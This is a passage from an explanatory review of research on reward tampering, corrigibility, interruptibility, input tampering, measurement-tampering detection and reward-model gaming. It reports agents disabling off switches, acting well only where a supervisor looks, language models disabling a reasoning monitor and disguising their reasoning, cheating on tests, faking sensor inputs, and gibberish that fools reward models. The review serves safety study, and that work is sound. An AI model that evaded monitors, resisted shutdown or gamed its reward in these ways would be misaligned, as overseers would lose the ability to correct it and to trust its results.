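The agent that ignores time-inconsistency also sets out to gather rocks. It crosses the user's tile because that route is shorter, the user corrects its settings, and from then on it gathers the diamond. It does not go looking for the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks for the whole run.

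### Three assumptions about the reward function

These conclusions assume that certain arrows are absent from the diagrams. The first assumption is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function. For example, suppose two trading programs can read each other's code, and each offers better terms to a partner whose reward function assigns reward for keeping promises. Each program then has a reason to rewrite its reward function, even judged by its current one, because doing so would get it better terms.

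The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might change its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A household robot could alter a setting to see whether anyone is home to change it back. This affects only the agent that considers time-inconsistency, because the agent that ignores it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions.

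The third assumption is that the reward function is *state-based*, meaning it scores the state of the world and does not depend on which reward function the agent has later. Suppose an owner wants a stable robot and deducts a point every time someone has to correct its settings. The robot then has a reason to avoid correction even if it ignores how a correction would change its later behaviour, because the correction itself loses it a point.

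Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will only partly satisfy these assumptions, and recommend judging each case separately. Privacy seems the hardest to guarantee for a capable agent that deals with people, because its developers and customers will want to know what it is optimising and will treat it accordingly.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

The idea of ignoring future changes comes from work on interrupting agents while they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has reason to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

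An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would do so again. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step they move that estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

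Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best available action came next, whatever actually happened. Sarsa uses the action that did come next, even if an operator forced it, so it learns to put a lower value on situations in which people interrupt it.

In one example with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, for a total of 1.8. It can instead enter a state where it earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, unless an operator forces it to take an action that earns nothing. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, entering that state is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to avoid the state, while Q-learning still enters it.

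Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When an operator overrides the agent, the update must use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could generate. High intelligence alone therefore does not make an agent resist interruption. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly to increase total reward, could be made safely interruptible as easily.

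Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the executed action may differ from the chosen one, such as when a safety filter intervenes or a motor is damaged. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the repaired update, while "Empirical Sarsa" uses the actions that were executed. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and favours those that collect the most reward.

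In one test, an agent chooses between a real task and a simulation of it. The real task gives a reward of 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function, while the simulation gives 0 and 1. Before the agent can act in the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the task with a penalty of 3. Two other tests use small grids, one with an off switch that the agent can disable and one with a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

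| Algorithm | Task with a supervisor | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit the real task and is caught | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | Tries to exploit the real task and is caught | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategy | Works honestly in simulation, exploits the real task | Disables it | Avoids |

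In the task with a supervisor, the evolution strategy earned the full 3 points by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the equation it solves in the long run. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

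Q-learning ignores interruptions, but that is only part of what a current-reward-function agent does. Q-learning still learns from observed reward, so it would learn to step on a setting tile if doing so raised that reward.

### Accidents and corrections

The whisky test shows the drawback of having an agent ignore changes to its own behaviour. Every algorithm that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm could get both right if the designers could choose which changes to treat as overrides and which as ordinary events in the world. But the designers would have to know in advance which changes they wanted the agent to accept.

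Reward functions involve the same trade-off. An agent that considers time-inconsistency has reason to protect its reward function against a software fault, a hacker or a fall that damages its memory, but also against its owner. An agent that ignores it lets its owner correct it, but has no reason to keep a hacker out or to prepare for a change it could easily predict. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down at two o'clock every night. Its operators would want it to leave its work in good order beforehand, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

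Openness to correction is worth more than protecting the reward function when the function is likely to contain mistakes and people can guard it by other means. Protection matters more when the function is already good and nobody will be there to repair damage, as on a distant spacecraft. A designer who is unsure about the function should probably choose openness, because an agent that protects the function would also protect any mistakes in it.

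### Goals that accept updates

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, but they disagree about what else corrigibility should require. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps an early requirement that the agent must not seek its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

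*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) turns almost any goal into a version under which the agent accepts updates. The construction first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. The agent can then keep its goal by refusing, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking the channel through which updates arrive.

The next step changes the reward. Let $a_0$ stand for taking action $a$ while refusing updates, and $a_1$ for taking the same action while accepting them. The agent receives

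$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i=1],$$

where $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total reward that the original goal $G$ would be expected to yield if the agent refused updates and kept pursuing $G$. The last term adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future goal. The prediction $Q_G$ supplies the long-term planning.

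For example, suppose an agent is heading for a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the path disables such requests. With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 7 | 7 |
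| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 7 | 7.1 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 4 | 8.1 |

The transformation makes going straight and accepting shutdown the best choice instead of the worst. The transformed agent scores its actions as if its present goal would last, as an agent that ignores time-inconsistency does. It differs from the agent in the off-switch game, which accepts shutdown because it is unsure what its user wants.

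Hudson's transformed agent accepts only updates that come through designated channels, which eases the trade-off between protection and openness. One test grid had two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of them designated. The agent was meant to accept the designated kind and disable the other. The transformed agent did this at a high rate. A standard agent, agents given extra rewards for updates, and an agent hard-coded to accept updates almost never did.

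Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until the first update request. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, an assumption much like the state-based one. It also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Another condition is harder to meet in practice. Every way of blocking updates must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because nothing deters it from using one that doesn't.

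The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the reward function comes too late to affect that reward. This timing does not prevent input tampering. If the original goal rewards what a camera shows, the prediction $Q_G$ gives a high value to holding a picture in front of the lens, and the transformation leaves that value unchanged.

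Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a second model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable this monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

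This is evidence that the models could follow a description of the goal. It is harder to show that training would instil the goal. The models continued to cheat in 92% of runs. Accepting correction did not improve the goal they had been given, so somebody still had to notice the problem and send an update. Hudson adds that whoever controls the designated channel could use it to turn an agent from a socially beneficial goal to private interests.

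## Can a goal be defined over the world rather than over the signal?

An agent that has no reason to rewrite its reward function may still have reason to feed it false information. If the function scores a cleaning robot's camera images, a photograph of a clean floor taped to the lens scores as well as a clean floor. Some researchers have therefore proposed scoring what the agent believes about the world instead of the signal it receives. Taping up the photograph should then not raise the robot's score, because the robot can work out that the floor is still dirty.

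### From observations to a model of the world

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced reward with a utility function written by the designers. His observation-utility maximiser chooses the actions for which it expects the highest value of

$$U(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_m, o_m),$$

where the $a$'s are its actions and the $o$'s its observations. The agent no longer has a reward channel to take over. It gains by setting some number to its maximum only if $U$ happens to give that a high value. (Dewey went on to consider agents that are unsure which utility function is right.)

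An agent still has a reason to tamper if its utility function depends only on its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has such a function, and it programs the delusion box to show it observations that satisfy its goal. Dewey's utility function can also depend on the agent's actions, so it can assign a high value to the sight of a clean floor after an hour of sweeping and a low value to the same sight after the agent has taped up a photograph.

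But nobody could write down the right value for every possible sequence of raw camera images and motor commands. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard divides the work into two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model. Let $h$ be the history, $q$ the learned model, and $z$ a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. The utility of the history is

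$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

an average over everything that may really have happened, weighted by how probable the model makes it.

Hibbard uses an invented world with three on-off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, to show why such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new value of $s$ depends on the previous values of $r$ and $v$, with a 1% chance of being flipped. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses $r$ correctly. It can also overwrite both observations with values it chooses.

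As long as the agent keeps watching, it can guess correctly every time, because $r$ is whatever $s$ was one step earlier. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last values it saw. Under Hibbard's equations, its guesses soon become 99% reliable, then 98%, and in the long run no better than a coin toss. The agent can't make up the loss by showing itself pleasant observations, because its model includes the fact that it produced them.

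The agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing, so it would neither lose nor gain by using the box. He also acknowledges that he argued from examples and did not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a counterexample to the stronger claim that any goal about the world is safe. Sensors and delusion boxes are part of the world too, so a utility function over states can refer to them. Suppose that $d_s$ is the distortion that the agent has applied to its reward in state $s$, and that the utility function is

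$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s)).$$

A utility function that scores a state by the reward as it appears after distortion gives the maximum score to a state in which the distortion turns every reward into 1. An agent with this function would therefore delude itself even if its beliefs were perfectly accurate. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by using utility functions that depend only on the "inner state", which excludes the distortion. The designer therefore has to make the goal refer to the world itself rather than to the agent's observations of it, even though a good world model contains both.

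### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid to analyse two designs against input tampering. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of its position, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's most recent observation of the goal area. The agent can tamper with its view by visiting two special tiles. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to its camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

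A standard agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The published drawing contains only one real diamond, which the agent can leave where it is.

Covering the lens to fake the reward function's input also hides the grid from the agent, because the two share a camera. This gives the agent some reason to leave the lens clear. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, so giving the evaluator its own sensors can strengthen the incentive to tamper with them.

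One of the two designs is a history-based reward function, which, like Dewey's, has access to every past action and observation. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then a history-based reward function exists that avoids input tampering. Their proof is that the function can check what the agent has done so far, so it can give reward only while the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for stepping up once, stepping right, and then stopping, which pushes the diamond into the goal area. An agent that visited the fake-diamond tile would get no reward.

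This result has almost no practical use, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who already knows the right sequence of moves can program it directly, without a reward function. Otherwise, the designer needs a function that recognises success from a history containing faked observations, and the proof does not show how to write one.

In the grid, a designer could write a reward function that replays the agent's moves, tracks which diamonds are fake, and counts the real ones. She would have to build a model of the grid into that function. An agent that plans ahead already has such a model, and the other design uses it.

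### Rewards computed from beliefs

Belief-based reward is Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's proposal. The agent's predictive model forecasts future observations from past observations and actions. It summarises the relevant part of the history in a belief state, which might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes this belief state as input, so observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

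In the grid, a belief-based agent that adds four fake diamonds to its view still believes the real diamond is where it was. A reward function that correctly reads this belief gives the agent no reward for the fakes.

The design creates a new target for tampering, because the reward now depends on how the predictive model represents its beliefs. Suppose the reward function treats the first number in the belief state as the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. One predictive model might express 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1), and an equally accurate one might express it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one model to the other, the same reward function would reward the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the grid had changed. Tampering could cause such a switch, but so could further training.

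As with changes to the reward function, the result depends on whether the agent takes this into account when it plans. An agent that does so may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because its diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{\text{PM}}_2 \to A_2 \to B_3 \to R_3.$$

Here $\Theta^{\text{PM}}_2$ is the predictive model at the second step, and $B_3$ is the belief state at the third step as the original model would represent it. To keep its later self working for the same goal, the agent could prevent its model from being trained further, but then it would stop learning. It could also let the model change, as long as someone adjusts the reward function to match.

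An agent that ignores future changes plans as if it would use its present predictive model to choose all its later actions. If it also does not expect to learn anything about the world from its later models, it has no instrumental goal to influence them. For this result, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

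Removing the incentive does not solve the problem of changing representations. If training turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), an agent that ignores changes will let this happen and then start keeping the diamond out of the goal area. Someone else has to notice and correct the reward function. An agent that considers changes would have reason to prevent the switch.

The main condition on this approach is that the reward function can accurately infer from the agent's belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards don't solve input tampering otherwise. The agent may instead get reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. For example, a function that learned to detect "diamond" from a few samples might respond the same way to the belief that there is a picture of a diamond on the lens. The agent would then tape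 the picture to the lens, knowing that it wasn't a real diamond.

The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the diamond's real position only if that position could affect a later observation. This condition holds in the grid because the agent can clear the fakes from its view and see the diamond again. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, the model could predict every future observation without tracking the diamond. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers can address this by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, so that the agent has an incentive to produce evidence of completion.

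### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows it completely and can write the utility function in terms of a finished model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't define such a function. The physical world falls between these cases, where the designer can only describe what she wants and rely on the agent to find a match in its learned model. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description could include a name, an address and photographs, but it may match nothing in the model or several things. Hibbard expects that designers who know the environment will be able to write descriptions flexible enough to work.

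Even a description that matches at first may stop matching as the agent learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers have defined this goal by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, which would leave its goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in a model.

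De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ a utility function on the states of $O_0$. If $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, the agent can score a new state by the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. He looks for the $\phi$, together with a translation in the other direction, that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. If the agent translates a state, predicts an action's effect and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as predicting directly. The two models should also predict the same sensory inputs.

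He tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first models the corridor as four cells, then discovers that it has five. It can see when it is at either end but can't tell the cells between them apart. A simple search, repeated ten times from random starting points, found a translation that matched each end of the old model to the same end of the new one, and the new middle cell about equally to the two old middle cells. The translated goal therefore gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

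The outcome is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the second cell of the longer corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The middle cell's utility comes from the structure of the two models, not from anyone's choice, and an agent that had to trade this goal against others would act on it.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't help the agent decide whether the best available translation is good enough. In the corridor example, the end cells look the same to the agent before and after the discovery, so the agent can use their appearance to carry the goal over to its new model. No sensor reading identifies a goal such as a person's wellbeing so reliably.

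An agent that maximises an input signal avoids ontological crises, because its inputs stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may manipulate it. A goal defined over the world is harder to fake, but it may lose its meaning as the agent learns.

### Rewards read from a language model's features

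In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with rewards taken from internal representations. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Their method uses probes, small classifiers that read a property, such as whether a claim is true, from a larger network's internal activity.

Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model from Google, answer about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, looked them up on the web and labelled each one. The team used these labels to train two probes on Gemma, one to find claims and one to estimate whether a claim was false.

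During reinforcement learning, the model had to keep, retract or correct each claim that the probes flagged. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma supplied in text. The reward probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the response, not that of the model being trained, so the trained model could change the reward only by writing something different.

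The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it generated 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the best. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves, and 35 from inserting the repairs while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. Without insertion, the reduction was 31%, and the original model achieved about the same reduction when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own repairs. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from the monitoring system rather than from a change in the model's tendencies. Computing the reward cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

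Prasad and colleagues checked whether training had made the reward probes unreliable by running them on the trained model's own activity and comparing the results with those from the frozen copy. The rates of successful repair were almost the same. The model had not learned to avoid the probes by saying less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. They conclude that in this case it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probes, but add that this might change with more optimisation.

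The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The comparison between the two sources of activity used one training run of only 360 steps. Gemini provided the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have passed from the labels into the results without lowering the score. However, Prasad and colleagues did check samples by hand.

Freezing the copy solves one problem with belief-based reward, because the representation that the probes read cannot change during training. But the frozen copy learns nothing new, so it may misclassify claims about things that only the trained model has learned. The trained model can still game the reward by finding sentences that the frozen copy wrongly represents as true. The experiment gave the model no opportunity to interfere with the labels, the probes or any sensor, so it tests whether a reward read from beliefs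 can teach a behaviour, not whether it deters tampering.

### Detecting false measurements

Designers could also keep the ordinary measurements and use the model's internal knowledge to detect when they are false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets to test this. Each dataset includes several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always correct in a small trusted subset. In a larger untrusted subset, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome did not occur, and these cases are not labeled in the detector's training data.

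In one collection, each example is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault containing a diamond. The program then measures the shine and hardness of the contents and prints a description of them. In one faked success, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

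Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector that scored real successes higher than faked ones. To do well, a detector has to use what the model represents about the vault, not just what it predicts the sensors will report. An accompanying post, also called *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, presents this as a case of eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that the model has and its overseers lack.

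| Collection | What really happened? | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story meet its profit target? | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | Three techniques beat the baselines but stayed well short of the ceiling |
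| Text properties | Did a text meet a certain condition? | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in an edited version | Two techniques beat the baselines but stayed short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of test cases | The simple baselines did better than the special techniques |

For the diamond collection, Roger and colleagues give conflicting reports of whether the four techniques came close to the ceiling, which is the score of a detector trained on the true answers. They say in one place that none did and in another that all four did.

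The technique that did best on the stories looks for failed tampering. If two measurements indicate success and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed. This works only if attempts at tampering sometimes fail and leave evidence behind. The text and function collections contain no strong evidence of such failures, which Roger and colleagues consider significantly unrealistic. But a more capable agent might also leave less evidence, because fewer of its attempts would fail halfway.

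Later work has broadened the search from false measurements to any unusual process behind a model's output. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag when a model's internal features differed substantially from those in its training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings but needs to improve before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

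Adversaries can also fool detectors that read internal features by disguising a network's representations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes a method that uses influence functions instead of representations. These functions estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output.

Roger and colleagues' detectors were tested on a fixed set of examples, and nobody was searching for fakes that the detectors would miss. If designers reward an agent for passing a detector, the agent has reason to search for them. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes in a benchmark might catch none of an agent's if the agent has learned to produce only fakes like the 5% it misses.

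## What happens when the reward function is learned from human judgements?

The designs described so far need a reward function that somebody has already written or trained. Nobody knows how to write one for answering emails or summarising a report, but people can often tell a good result from a bad one. In reward modelling, people judge examples of an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and designers train the agent using those predictions as its reward.

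When the reward function is learned from human judgements, the reward process contains a learned model and the people who train it instead of a fixed program. A capable agent may be able to influence the model and the people.

### From comparisons to a reward

With language models, the procedure usually starts with two answers to the same prompt. A person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, engineers fit a reward model $R_\theta(x,y)$, a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

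$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y^w) - R_\theta(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y^w$ to answer $y^l$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y^w) - R_\theta(x,y^l)\big)$ over all comparisons.

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The formula then predicts this choice with a probability of 73%, and the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would change the model more. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, this objective does not require absolute scores. Only the difference between the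 scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. This makes the method affordable, but most of the training then relies on the reward model's predictions of how people would judge the answers.

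### The case for learning the reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a research programme based on this method. One of its two assumptions is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most humans learn what others want, and machine learning can already handle vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples.

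The other assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer may be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

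If both assumptions are right, people can train an agent to do things they cannot do themselves. An agent that imitates people can't do much better than they do, whereas an agent trained on a reward model can find its own method of reaching a result that people recognise as good. Engineers can also test the reward model separately, on judgements they held back from its training. If the agent then behaves badly, they have some idea whether it learned the wrong goal or failed to pursue the right one.

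Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling would be a "one-stop solution" to a class of problems, including agents that disable their off switch or cheat when nobody is watching. Their argument that a suitable reward function exists closely resembles the existence proof for history-based reward functions. They acknowledge that a model may be unable to learn such a function from a realistic amount of feedback.

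### Agents that help people to judge

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for results that are too long or too technical for a person to evaluate. People train a first agent, $A_1$, using only their own judgement. Each agent $A_{k-1}$ then helps them judge the work of the next agent, $A_k$.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give it feedback, the user would have to read each novel in full. Assistant agents could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, so people can train an agent for it with ordinary reward modelling.

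An analogy with logic shows what the extra level might add. Without help, the agent proposes a result $x$ and the user checks whether some condition $\varphi(x)$ holds. With an assistant, the problem can take the form

$$\exists x \, \forall y \;\; \varphi(x,y),$$

in which one agent looks for a result $x$ that withstands every response $y$ the assistant can find. The user only has to judge one response at a time. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all", and so extends the range of problems that people could supervise in principle.

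Two difficulties remain open. Small mistakes by one agent might lead to larger mistakes in the next. The user also has to break the evaluation into parts that cover everything she cares about. If nobody checks whether the novel copies passages from other books, for example, the agent has no reason to avoid copying. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to point out what these parts leave out, and they present the scheme as a research direction that may not succeed.

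Recursive reward modelling also adds the assistants' summaries and checks to the process that determines the reward. The writing agent could therefore raise its novel's score by misleading the assistant, without misleading the user directly. The logical analogy assumes that the assistant looks for the best objection, so it doesn't cover an assistant that the writing agent has fooled or won over.

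### How fragile reward models are

A reward model can be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from, and reinforcement learning searches for answers that score highly whether or not the score is deserved. Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

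Much newer models have the same weakness. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find meaningless text that reward models score highly. The main target of the project, called TOMPA, was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They used eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared every response with an answer to the same prompt by OpenAI's GPT-5.

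| Text scored | Average score, top-ranked model | Beat GPT-5's answer | Average score, second model | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Gibberish found by training, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish found by training, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A response made of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gap between version 1 and GPT-5 on the top-ranked model implies a chance of about one in ten million that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

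The reward models fail on specific patterns that a search has to find. They don't simply give high marks to anything unfamiliar, as the low scores for random gibberish show. The failures can also be hard to spot in advance. When Zhang and colleagues cut the version 1 responses short, the average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full length of 2,048.

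This is reward gaming rather than tampering, because the reward model was unchanged and received exactly the text it was supposed to score. Zhang and colleagues made gaming easier than it normally is by building their set-up to search outside readable language and switching off the usual penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The result therefore shows that such text exists and that reinforcement learning can find it using only the scores, but not that ordinary training would end in gibberish.

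Readable text can also cause reward models to misrank answers. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, a reward model scored the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, 2 August 1776, above 4 July. The ranking reversed after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong one calling it helpful and safe. This is weaker evidence than the reversals they produced by rewording both answers without changing their meaning, because a reader might reasonably take a warning into account.

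A high benchmark rank is only limited evidence that a reward model will work well in training. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models generalise poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and formats, and that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons may not match how well it works as a training signal. More detailed feedback doesn't necessarily help. Reward models that score every step of an argument can lead to severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, possibly because they have too few labelled steps to learn from.

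### What reward modelling does about tampering

A better reward model would give an agent fewer flaws to exploit. Leike and colleagues say that improving the model can solve gaming in principle, but that uncertainty about whether it can do so in practice may be the method's greatest weakness. Tampering, by contrast, bypasses or changes the model. They list four targets for it: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model scores, the code that runs it and the place in memory that holds the result. The last three exist for any reward function, but feedback becomes a target when the reward function is learned from human judgements.

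Designers could protect the feedback by collecting it all first and then freezing the reward model, so that nothing the agent did later could affect what the model had learned. But nobody could then correct the loopholes an agent found, and the Atari agent did exploit a frozen model. For this reason, Leike and colleagues recommend continuing to collect feedback while the agent learns, so that the user can spot attempts at hacking and penalise them.

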